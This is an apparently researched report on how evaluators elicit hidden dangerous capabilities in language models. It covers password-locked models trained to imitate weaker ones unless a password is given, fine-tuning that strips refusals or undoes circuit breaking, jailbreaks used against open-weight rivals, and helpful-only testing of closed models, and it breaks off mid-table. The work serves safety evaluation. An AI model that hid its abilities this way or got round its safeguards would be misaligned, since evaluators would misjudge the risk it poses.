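In an invented example, two models each train on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both finish at 0.1 bits. The first already has the skill and reaches 0.1 after two examples, so its total loss is 2 × 1 + 98 × 0.1 = 11.8 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 = 10 leaves an EDL of 1.8 bits. The second keeps guessing for 80 examples before it learns the skill, so its total loss is 80 × 1 + 20 × 0.1 = 82 bits and its EDL is 72 bits. An evaluator who looked only at the scores before and after training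 could not tell the models apart, although the second absorbed 40 times as much information as the first.

EDL passes a useful sanity check: when researchers shuffle the labels so that there is nothing to learn, it falls to about zero, however long training lasts. Donoway and colleagues also summarise an experiment in which they taught models a skill in advance, such as multiplication in a different notation, and then measured how much information the main task needed. This teaching reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they knew it was there, so the result is good evidence that EDL responds to whether a model already has the skill.

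They also found that the information absorbed per example falls steadily as the dataset grows if the skill is hidden, but rises at first if the skill is new, because a model may need to see many separate pieces before any of them helps with a new question. An early jump in the score can also come from learning the format of the answers, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

An evaluator could calculate EDL from ordinary training records and a held-out test. So far, the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, and Donoway and colleagues' experiments used arithmetic and reasoning tasks on models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Bits That Count* extends the results to science questions and reading comprehension. Neither work reports a test on weapons-related knowledge. EDL also depends on the training procedure, so figures from two laboratories would be hard to compare.

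### Models built to hide a skill

Nobody can be sure in advance what skills are hidden in an ordinary model, so Greenblatt and colleagues hid some deliberately. They trained a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the coding version, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. The team then tried to recover the skill by fine-tuning without the password, and compared the resulting score with the model's score when the password was present.

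The experiments covered code, mathematics, explanations of errors in code, multiple-choice questions and a small artificial task. When answers were long, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single letter carries much less information than a worked answer and is easier to memorise. Given good demonstrations, the models came close to the scores they reached with the password on every task except explaining errors, where they fell well short.

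The gains also spread beyond the training material. In mathematics, training on 512 demonstrations from one category of problem completely unlocked the other categories. Training on either code or mathematics improved performance on both, even when each domain had its own password. On the multiple-choice questions, how far the gains spread varied by subject.

Training on a domain that had never been locked did not work very well, whereas Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data undid unlearning. Locking and unlearning may differ in how hard they are to reverse. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't assume that training on harmless questions, which the model already answers, will bring out all of its hidden capability on dangerous ones.

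Fine-tuning also fell short when the demonstrations came from a mediocre model. The locked model ended up better than its teacher but often far below the score it reached with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a 2024 Anthropic evaluation, which elicited Claude 3's CBRN capabilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem has probably grown since, because models now outscore human experts on some biology tests, and demonstrations written by those experts might keep such models from performing at their best.

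Reinforcement learning can avoid this limit, since it needs only a way to recognise good answers. It recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and in explaining errors. It did much worse in mathematics, because the weak behaviour the model was imitating produced very few correct solutions to reward. A model that refused every question would presumably present the same problem. Training first on demonstrations of middling quality and then switching to reinforcement learning often worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

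These results may still make elicitation look easier than it is. The training that locked each model also taught it to give strong answers when given the password, so the hidden skill may have been easier to bring out than one that a model picked up in pretraining and never displayed. An experiment on very small models tested part of this concern by locking them from the start of training instead of afterwards. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data, though the amount was still small.

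Greenblatt and colleagues did not compare fine-tuning with prompting, and they warn that their models are poorly suited to that comparison because they did not specifically try to make the locks resist clever prompts. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared the two methods on ordinary password-locked models and on more resistant ones built with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen subjects. Prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the more resistant models. An evaluation that uses only prompting could therefore look thorough on a multiple-choice benchmark and still miss the ability to produce a long, working answer, which is closer to what an attacker would want.

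### Can fine-tuning bound what prompts will find?

Most users of a public model can only send it prompts. An evaluator may try hundreds of prompts without eliciting a capability, and someone else may find one that works a month after release. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests that alter the model can warn evaluators that such a prompt may exist. They used various methods to suppress knowledge of dual-use biology in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then measured how much of that knowledge each test could recover from the 65 resulting versions.

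Fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five input-only methods on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed its own input-only method, which it kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat that method on 60 of the 65 models.

A fine-tuned score was usually a safe upper estimate of what prompting could achieve, though on five of the models (about 8%) the institute's method did better. The evidence comes from variants of one small model. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the worst result that prompts would produce. Predictions from other prompt tests alone had a correlation of 0.77 with the true result, and adding the tests that alter the model raised it modestly to 0.83.

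The tightness of this upper estimate depends on whether fine-tuning reveals knowledge or teaches it. If fine-tuning only brings out what the model already knows, a clever prompt might eventually do the same, and the estimate is a fair warning of what users could achieve. If it also teaches the model new biology, the score will exceed what a user could reach by prompting alone. Che and colleagues used biology papers in their strongest fine-tuning tests, so the models may have learned some new biology. But the training was very brief, which suggests that most of the knowledge was already present. Longer training on models without that knowledge supports the same interpretation.

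### Models that never learned the biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on text from which an automatic filter had removed documents that appeared to concern dual-use biology. The stricter filter removed between 8% and 9.4% of the documents, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. On WMDP's biology questions, the filtered models scored near chance when they had to judge possible answers without seeing a list of options.

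The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the parameters) and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The models remained resistant throughout, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Resistance here means that the models learned the material slowly and incompletely. This is roughly what one would expect, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to pretrain each model.

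In the same study's irrelevant-data check, fine-tuning on general encyclopaedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking in models that had learned the biology in pretraining and had it suppressed afterwards. The models had the same design and the same amount of pretraining, so this is close to the controlled comparison an evaluator would want. Almost any further training can bring out knowledge a model already has, but a model that lacks the knowledge is unlikely to gain it without training on the subject.

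However, attacks on the filtered models' internal activity were surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores. The attacks did not work when the models had to answer without a list of options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Some of the improvement after elicitation may therefore come from better test-taking rather than from knowledge of biology that elicitation revealed or taught.

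A filtered model can still use the missing information if it is supplied in the prompt. The team tested this with 1,000 questions that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of scientific papers, with instructions to make each one hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking to these models prevented this, but none of the defences the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

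A model that needs the abstract doesn't possess the knowledge by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, just as a model that needs the dictionary doesn't know French. Such a model could still help an attacker who has the abstract, but someone who already has a text that makes the answer trivial gains very little from the model. The experiment doesn't test the more worrying case, in which a model combines many scattered documents into something its user could not have worked out alone. Evaluators should therefore test a filtered model with search tools and documents available, on tasks that need more than looking up a fact.

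Filtering also seems to work much better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered to remove toxic and generally harmful text were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, while a willingness to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts. If so, refusals would be easy to train away in any model, filtered or not, and filtering would help by reducing the dangerous knowledge a model could share once it stopped refusing.

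This evidence comes from fairly small models without assistant training. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once the unfiltered one reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Larger models might infer more of the missing material from related subjects. OpenAI's gpt-oss, with its reduced biology data, probably falls between the filtered and unfiltered cases.

### Does a refusal change anything inside the model?

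All the tests so far use a model's behaviour after training as evidence of its knowledge. Researchers can also examine its internal activity while it refuses. In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) tried this on two small models from Google's Gemma family, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into separate features. He labelled some features as linked to hazardous biology and others as linked to refusing. He reasoned that if a refusal was more than superficial, the hazard features should become mostly inactive when the model refused.

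Hazard features often stayed active when the models refused prompts. Gemma 2 2B, for example, refused 67 of 100 explicit prompts in the most hazardous tier, and the features stayed active in 39 of those refusals. We would expect this if refusal training hides knowledge without removing it.

The evidence is very weak, though. DeLeeuw chose the features by statistical association, and on inspection many of them responded to general technical vocabulary. The hazard features were also active in 19 of the model's 24 refusals on dual-use prompts, a higher proportion than on the hazardous prompts. When he recalibrated his overall score on differently worded prompts, the order of the hazard tiers reversed.

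Even with perfect features, a model presumably has to recognise a dangerous subject to refuse it, so some feature activity would be normal and wouldn't prove that the model could answer correctly. DeLeeuw built the project alone over a hackathon weekend, and no journal has reviewed it. It shows what a future method might look like, but an evaluator couldn't rely on it today.

### Does the distinction matter to an evaluator?

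If an attacker can afford the fine-tuning, the resulting help is just as dangerous whether the training revealed the knowledge or taught it. A worst-case estimate that subtracted the taught part from the score would therefore understate the risk from an open-weight model.

Donoway and colleagues observe that people with few resources may be able to elicit a hidden capability using little data and computing power, while teaching a new one presents a higher and more predictable barrier. Computing time is probably the smaller part of that barrier, since O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps of training could run several thousand for little more money. Good data is harder to get. The WMDP questions and datasets, which are fairly harmless, cost over $200,000 to create, and a collection of dangerous material would need rarer expertise.

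An evaluator can account for this by reporting more than one score and the training and data each required. For example, a model might score 10% as released, 60% after brief training that contains no biology, and 70% after long training on a dataset that specialists assembled. Almost anyone with the parameters and some technical skill could produce the first 50-point gain. Only a team with the specialists' data, or something like it, could add the last 10 points, and such a team might already know much of what the model would tell it. For a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, the 60% score is the better guide to what a jailbreak might release, and the 70% score matters mainly if someone steals the parameters.

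The difference in cost between teaching a model a new capability and revealing a hidden one may not last once the model's weights are public. One well-funded group could pay for the training and post the retrained model online, and others could then download it instead of paying to train their own.

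## What did worst-case fine-tuning of open-weight models find?

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, a team at the company fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyber attacks, with a well-funded attacker in mind. They tested the retrained versions but did not release them. Wallace and colleagues called the method malicious fine-tuning and published the study on August 5, 2025. A version later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They wanted to know how gpt-oss compared with models people could already use, and how much more an attacker could get out of it by retraining it.

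The study covers the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 117 billion parameters. OpenAI's safety policy also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research. The team did no malicious fine-tuning for this capability, because gpt-oss was not close to the policy's High level and a little more training was unlikely to bring it there.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The study assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good systems for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can do a lot of further training but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

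Computing costs alone may not be what stops this attacker. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. That figure excludes staff, data and failed experiments, so expertise may separate the attacker from a real developer more than computing power does.

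OpenAI used the same reinforcement-learning system it uses for its own reasoning models. Few outsiders are likely to have had anything as good in 2025, so the study probably overstates what most attackers could have done then. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help to novices, but Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have.

Some people who might make the model more dangerous fall outside these assumptions. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the study's methods before the release. It gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. Even if the start-up meant no harm, anyone could then download a model with more biological knowledge than OpenAI's imagined attacker could have added.

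The team aimed to remove the model's refusals and to raise its skill in each field. A further round of reinforcement learning cut the refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. To raise its skill in biology, the team trained it to use a web browser more effectively and to work on specialist problems. The team also tested a version with only the refusals removed, which helps to partly separate the effects of the two steps.

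### Biology scores after fine-tuning

The team used four in-house biology tests to compare the fine-tuned model with human experts, OpenAI's closed model o3, and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). The table gives the results for the fully fine-tuned gpt-oss. "Level" means the difference was small or within the margin of error.

| Test | Expert baseline | Against experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
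|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20% | above | below | level with all three |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | not above | one point above | level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above all three |

The model did well at writing out what it knew but badly at working out why an experiment had failed. ProtocolQA tests this kind of troubleshooting with 108 questions. Each presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, describes what happened when someone followed it, and asks for a correction. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the human scores.

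OpenAI's two documents describe the 54% baseline differently. Wallace and colleagues call it the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card calls it the experts' consensus. The model card also gives the median expert's score, 42%. Every model scored below that too, so gpt-oss was worse than a typical expert at this task, whatever the 54% represents.

The choice of baseline matters much more for tacit knowledge, which people in a field learn from practice or from each other and rarely write down. The 80% figure comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each multiple-choice question. A group's most common answer is usually better than one member's, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. In the model card, every model scored above 63% and none scored above 80%. The same result could therefore support the claim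 that gpt-oss beats most experts or that it falls short of experts.

TroubleshootingBench is a harder version of the ProtocolQA task that uses unpublished procedures. No model reached the human baseline, which is again the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The test has only 52 questions, so each one counts for nearly two percentage points, but both the released gpt-oss and the fine-tuned version still beat the other open-weight models by a statistically significant margin.

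Wallace and colleagues compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, so refusals didn't lower o3's scores. They chose that version to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model through jailbreaks, or by splitting a harmful request into parts that look innocent. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 only on tacit knowledge, and only by a point. They tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. When OpenAI tested the version it released, o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge as well.

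SecureBio ran four more tests, covering work with particular pathogens, basic molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and expertise that few biologists have. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also questioned the models by hand and gave them longer tasks. Across all of this work, the model card rates fine-tuned gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

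The virology scores can't fairly be compared with the 22% that the average expert scored on the original set of questions, which includes photographs from laboratories. Because gpt-oss reads only text, the team used the 101 questions that can be answered without a picture, and these may be easier or harder than the rest. Being limited to text also makes gpt-oss less useful to someone who needs help interpreting what they see in a laboratory.

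On Gryphon, the other open-weight models scored within the margin of error of fine-tuned gpt-oss, although nobody had fine-tuned them for this study. The team got past their refusals with jailbreaks and repeated attempts. On this test, a seven-figure attack on gpt-oss produced about what a person could already get from a free model with a good prompt.

### Where the biology gains came from

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and to web browsing. Refusals mattered mainly on Gryphon Free Response and explain very little of the gain on the other tests. OpenAI found that the model never refused on ProtocolQA, for example. Browsing probably accounts for much of the gain on the other tests, though the specialist training may also have contributed.

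A browser can supply information that the model never learned, which removing refusals can't do. An attacker can easily connect a model to a browser, so a worst-case test should include one. But the attacker could also use the browser without the model, so the test score doesn't show how much the model added.

Browsing could also let the model find the answers online, so the team blocked websites likely to contain them. They used a classifier to flag possible cheating and reviewed those cases by hand.

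The specialist training was the part most likely to teach the model something new. Early experiments had shown that correcting laboratory procedures was the skill furthest below the expert level, so the team trained the model on that in particular. The model still scored below the experts, even though it no longer refused requests, had a browser, used its highest reasoning setting and had practised the task. This is much better evidence that the model lacks the skill than a low score from the released model would be, although more or better practice might have helped.

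### Two attempts to find more

An attacker can also use more computing power on each question. The team tried majority voting, in which the model answers a multiple-choice question many times independently and the most common answer counts. More votes did not improve the score on the tacit-knowledge test.

Voting removes random mistakes but leaves consistent ones. Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them the model picks the right answer 80% of the time. On the other four it picks the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A single attempt at each question gives an expected score of 6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.3 = 6. With enough votes the model gets the first six right almost every time and the other four wrong almost every time, so it still scores 6. We would expect a flat result like the one for gpt-oss if many of its errors were consistent, as they would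 be if it had learned something wrongly or not at all.

The team also tested whether halving the weight of some biology data in pretraining had weakened gpt-oss's knowledge of biology. They compared it with o4-mini, a small closed model with similar scores on general tests, for which OpenAI had not halved the weight of this data. After the team trained away o4-mini's refusals in the same way, gpt-oss did not fall behind it in biology, which suggests that the halving had not done much damage.

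This helps to place gpt-oss between the filtered and unfiltered models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Halving a dataset removes much less than their filter did, and a fact that appears in many documents will probably survive. This comparison suggests that gpt-oss is close to the unfiltered end. But o4-mini and gpt-oss are different models with different training, so a small loss of knowledge could easily have gone unnoticed.

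Wallace and colleagues conclude that attackers may not make quick gains by adding ordinary biology text back into gpt-oss. They are less sure about the hazardous documents that OpenAI's filter removed altogether. They didn't try restoring those documents, and they say that doing so might have raised the scores further.

### Why fine-tuning added so little in cyber

The cyber half of the study used the same general approach, but it barely improved the model's performance. The main tests were capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a prepared computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Fine-tuning slightly raised the score on professional-level challenges, but the change was within the margin of error, and the result was three percentage points below o3's, according to the model card. The team also used five simulated networks in which a model has to carry out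 an attack from start to finish, and every model scored 0% without hints.

Removing refusals and adding browsing had both helped in biology, but they helped little in cybersecurity. The released model refused none of the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%.

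Most failures had little to do with cybersecurity knowledge. The model misjudged time limits, gave up on promising approaches too early or guessed instead of waiting for a slow command to finish. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks with tools, so brief cybersecurity training was unlikely to fix the problems that remained.

The team also trained gpt-oss to imitate a stronger model's successful solutions, and had it propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

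An attacker could also just keep trying. To estimate how far that would go, the team fitted a curve to the scores:

share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of solving a challenge in one attempt and *k* is the number of attempts. The exponent *α* is 1 if the attempts are fully independent and lower if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If *p* were 5%, for example, solving 75% of the challenges would take about 27 attempts with an *α* of 1 and about 730 with an *α* of 0.5. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts.

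That number is an extrapolation, but it gives a rough idea of how many attempts an attacker would need. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker might be willing to make hundreds of attempts when searching published code for flaws, because nobody is watching. Someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed long before making that many.

Repeated attempts would presumably help less in biology. In a capture-the-flag challenge, finding the hidden text confirms that an attempt has worked. A novice with 367 different laboratory plans has no comparably easy way to identify the good one.

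In cyber, the released gpt-oss already performed about as well as OpenAI could make it perform. Unlike on Gryphon, testing the released model without further fine-tuning would have given a nearly accurate estimate of its worst-case capability.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine its methods while the work was under way. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run of the method on o4-mini. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea.

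METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of the four biology tests then in use on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. Since o3 was close to the High threshold, a model that also beat the experts on ProtocolQA might have reached it.

In response to the review, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated what models could do, and tested all the models again. It gave gpt-oss more training on similar problems, so that a low score would be stronger evidence that the model lacked the ability. It also created TroubleshootingBench to check the result with material that no model could have seen online. gpt-oss still fell short on both tests, which strengthened the case for release.

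METR's main complaint concerned the criteria for High. It had asked OpenAI to state clearly which results would put a model at that level, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat, and why. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

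OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after the fine-tuning. An outsider can check that the model scored below 54% on ProtocolQA, but not whether 54% was the right threshold or whether a model could reach High while scoring below it. This weakens a conclusion that otherwise looks well supported. The model card does call the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench an "indicative threshold", which partly answers these questions for one test. By October 2026 OpenAI had published at least one other figure of this kind, the 80% mark in the addendum on GPT-Rosalind-6.

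According to the model card, at least one reviewer also recommended that OpenAI drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, arguing that the test gave a safety signal it couldn't get elsewhere. OpenAI was right to give these tests so much weight if a novice can make a weapon only by solving unexpected laboratory problems. But if good written instructions are enough for some weapons, the model's above-expert score on Gryphon Free Response is more worrying than the final judgement suggests.

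OpenAI also declined a proposal to calculate what an open-weight model adds when closed models refuse. It reasoned that the calculation would show little because closed models had not refused its harmless test questions, except on Gryphon. That was a fair description of closed models in 2025, but the argument is less convincing now that filters on some of them block hundreds of harmless biology questions.

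METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the numbers in METR's own table add up to eight. The difference is probably the request for clear criteria, which METR classed as only partly addressed. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the outside reviewers and says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says these conditions did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a passage comparing what the published paper and the confidential draft said about the thresholds. Readers therefore can't tell what, if anything, OpenAI changed in its explanation of the High threshold between the two versions.

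### Which way the errors point

Some of the study's weaknesses make its estimate of the worst case too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and left out many skills. They gave the model basic browser and terminal tools, but other researchers have got better results from systems in which several models divide up a task. A patient attacker could improve both the training data and the tools.

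The comparison with other open-weight models has a different bias, because the team fine-tuned only gpt-oss. The results therefore understate the rivals' worst case and exaggerate any lead gpt-oss has over them. This supports OpenAI's claim that releasing gpt-oss would add little, because the model had only a small lead even with this advantage. But the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the rivals might be after the same fine-tuning. The team did include Perplexity's Deep Research, apparently a version of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, to get some idea of what a browser would add.

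Test scores also miss some things that matter to an attacker. The team mentions ease of use and how often a model makes false statements. According to the model card, the larger gpt-oss model without a browser gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A novice who can't recognise a wrong answer might find such a model much less helpful than its biology scores imply.

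The comparison with other models also went out of date quickly. When SecureBio ran its tests, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the best open-weight model available, and fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out before the study was finished, and OpenAI tested them and found them competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. The estimated harm from releasing gpt-oss fell within weeks because other companies had released more capable models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could together reach High even if each adds very little, so developers should consider the absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

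The other point of comparison, o3, is also out of date. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model weaker than o3 should be below High as well. That inference depends on the judgement about o3, which rested on the criteria METR could not see. OpenAI had also treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss. Its models have become much more capable since, so showing today that an open-weight model is weaker than the best closed models would not show that it is below High.

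OpenAI's study carefully estimates what a well-funded and skilled attacker could have done with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. The model's weights haven't changed since then, but the methods for retraining them have presumably improved. An attacker today could use newer training techniques and tools, as well as examples from stronger models, that OpenAI's team didn't have. The estimate therefore becomes a less reliable upper limit each year that people can still download the model.

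Wallace and colleagues wrote in their first abstract that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the abstract of the later conference version, they wrote that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release "is limited". They relied on the same comparisons in both versions and did not claim in either that the harm is zero. In the original paper, they also expected that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. A developer who ran the same study on those models might have to conclude that the weights should stay private, unless someone finds a reliable way to make a model resist retraining.

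Two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, have since jointly assessed an open-weight model, Kimi K3. They published the assessment after Moonshot launched the model as a service on July 16, 2026, while the weights were still due to follow by July 27. This timing left a short period in which a worst-case result could still influence the decision to release the weights. However, the assessment covered only cyber, where fine-tuning had added almost nothing to gpt-oss, and not biology, where it had made the most difference.

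## How do developers test closed models with refusals removed?

Developers test helpful-only versions of their closed models to estimate what a customer could obtain by getting past the refusals and filters. Such a customer is a more likely attacker than someone who retrains the model, because the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers. Retraining was a greater concern for OpenAI with gpt-oss, whose parameters anyone can download.

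In July 2026, for example, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign on its own. The finished model refused, so the only evidence of its ability came from the helpful-only version, which fell well short of what the task required.

### Where a helpful-only version comes from

To make a helpful-only version of a model, developers can take a snapshot (a copy saved during training) from before the model learned to refuse and continue training it for usefulness alone. They can also take a model that already refuses and train it further, rewarding it for complying. OpenAI used the second method on gpt-oss and o4-mini.

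Either way, the resulting model can differ from the released one in more than its refusals. An early snapshot lacks whatever the developer taught the model later, which could include much scientific knowledge or skill with tools. Training a model to comply can also change its other behavior, and it made the Llama models' open-ended answers worse. A model trained to comply with every request might also be less likely to tell a user that a plan won't work, which would make it a worse scientific adviser.

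Testing several versions gives some protection against this. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of its dangerous-capability tests for that model, which used two partly trained snapshots as well as the final model and a helpful-only version.

### Which version of Claude Mythos 5.1 took which test

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical parameters but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, whose filters block much dual-use biology, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage as having no safeguards, but it isn't a helpful-only model, and on some tests it was still prone to refusals that would have lowered its scores.

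Anthropic ran some of its tests of Mythos 5.1 on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. People who questioned the model by hand generally used this snapshot, with web search, research tools and extended reasoning. Several automated test scores for CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, also came from it. Anthropic ran the automated tests for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, on the final version of the model. Those tests use fairly harmless material, so refusals were presumably not a problem.

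Anthropic's account is inconsistent, though. Its summary puts every test on the final snapshot, which can't be right if several scores came from an earlier one. It also doesn't identify those scores. If the earlier snapshot was the weaker of the two, the final model could do better than the published figures once its refusals were out of the way. (The helpful-only version also refused or underperformed now and then, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.)

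### The automated results and CB-1

Two of the automated tests for known weapons are long virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with SecureBio and the firms Deloitte and Signature Science. The model works as an agent and has to plan a complex process for acquiring a pathogen from start to finish. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other, both above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 for a notable score.

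On the Virology Capabilities Test, it scored 0.58, more than two and a half times the expert average of 0.221. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 0.59, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. Anthropic had just updated its version of the test to suit the reasoning settings of newer models. On the old version, Opus 5 had scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 had scored 0.56, so the update reversed their order. A difference of three or four points between two models on this test therefore means very little, but the 36-point lead over the experts is far too large to be explained by changes like these.

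Another test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past synthesis companies' screening and still work. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, while Anthropic's lower level of concern requires meeting them for all ten. Anthropic plans to drop the test because the automatic grader can reject valid designs and accept ones that would not work.

Anthropic concludes from these results and its other tests that the model's capabilities may cross the CB-1 threshold. The scores probably had little influence on its choice of safeguards, because Anthropic had already treated less capable models as having CB-1 capabilities and was very unlikely to loosen the safeguards for a more capable one. The safeguards would presumably have been the same if the model had scored 0.79 on the first virology task.

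### The CB-2 judgement

Concluding that a model is below a threshold requires stronger elicitation than concluding that it may be above one, because any hidden ability could overturn the first conclusion. For CB-2, Anthropic used two automated tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Both rely on unpublished data, so the model can't have seen the answers in training.

In one test, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an experiment that it knows nothing about. It predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones to score highly. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology have done the same task in two to three hours. Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, scientific software and a million tokens, and ran it eight times. On average, the model scored above the 75th percentile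 of the human participants at design and the 90th at prediction. One of the eight runs beat the best human at prediction.

In the other test, the model has to predict which altered versions of a virus's protein shell will assemble properly. The virus is harmless and is used in gene therapy. Without any training data for the task, the model did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a specialised protein model.

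Mythos 5.1 passed at least one of Anthropic's marks on each test, but Anthropic still judged that it does not reach CB-2. Anthropic calls both tests "necessary but insufficient" as indicators. Its judgement depended more on the human testers, who found that the model rarely produced original ideas, made overoptimistic plans and sometimes misreported the literature.

But most of those testers had the earlier helpful-only snapshot, and Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses are worse in that snapshot than in the final model. The finding that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 therefore relies most on the version that was most likely to underperform. Consistent with this concern, the automated tests showed modest gains over Mythos 5 overall, while the biology testers who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 as equal or worse.

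Anthropic reasonably answers that it readily saw similar weaknesses in the final model. Better prompts and supporting software reduced some of them but didn't supply the missing ideas. Anthropic accepts that using the weaker version modestly lowers its confidence, and is working on the problem for future tests. It also gave Mythos 5.1 the same extra restrictions on dual-use biology as Mythos 5, which limits the damage if its judgement is wrong.

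The definition of CB-2 also affects the result. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's 2026 revision made the threshold strictly harder to reach, because it now counts only replacing world-leading specialists. Several lesser barriers may together stop people, in which case a model could lower many of them and still stay below CB-2. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* similarly concludes from the experts' descriptions that the model would be extremely helpful to a weapons project despite its mistakes.

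### How OpenAI counts refusals

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four biology tests for the High threshold. OpenAI ran them on a version of the model that still refused requests, and it gives two scores for each test, one unadjusted and one that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Mark for High | Score as it stands | Refusals counted as correct |
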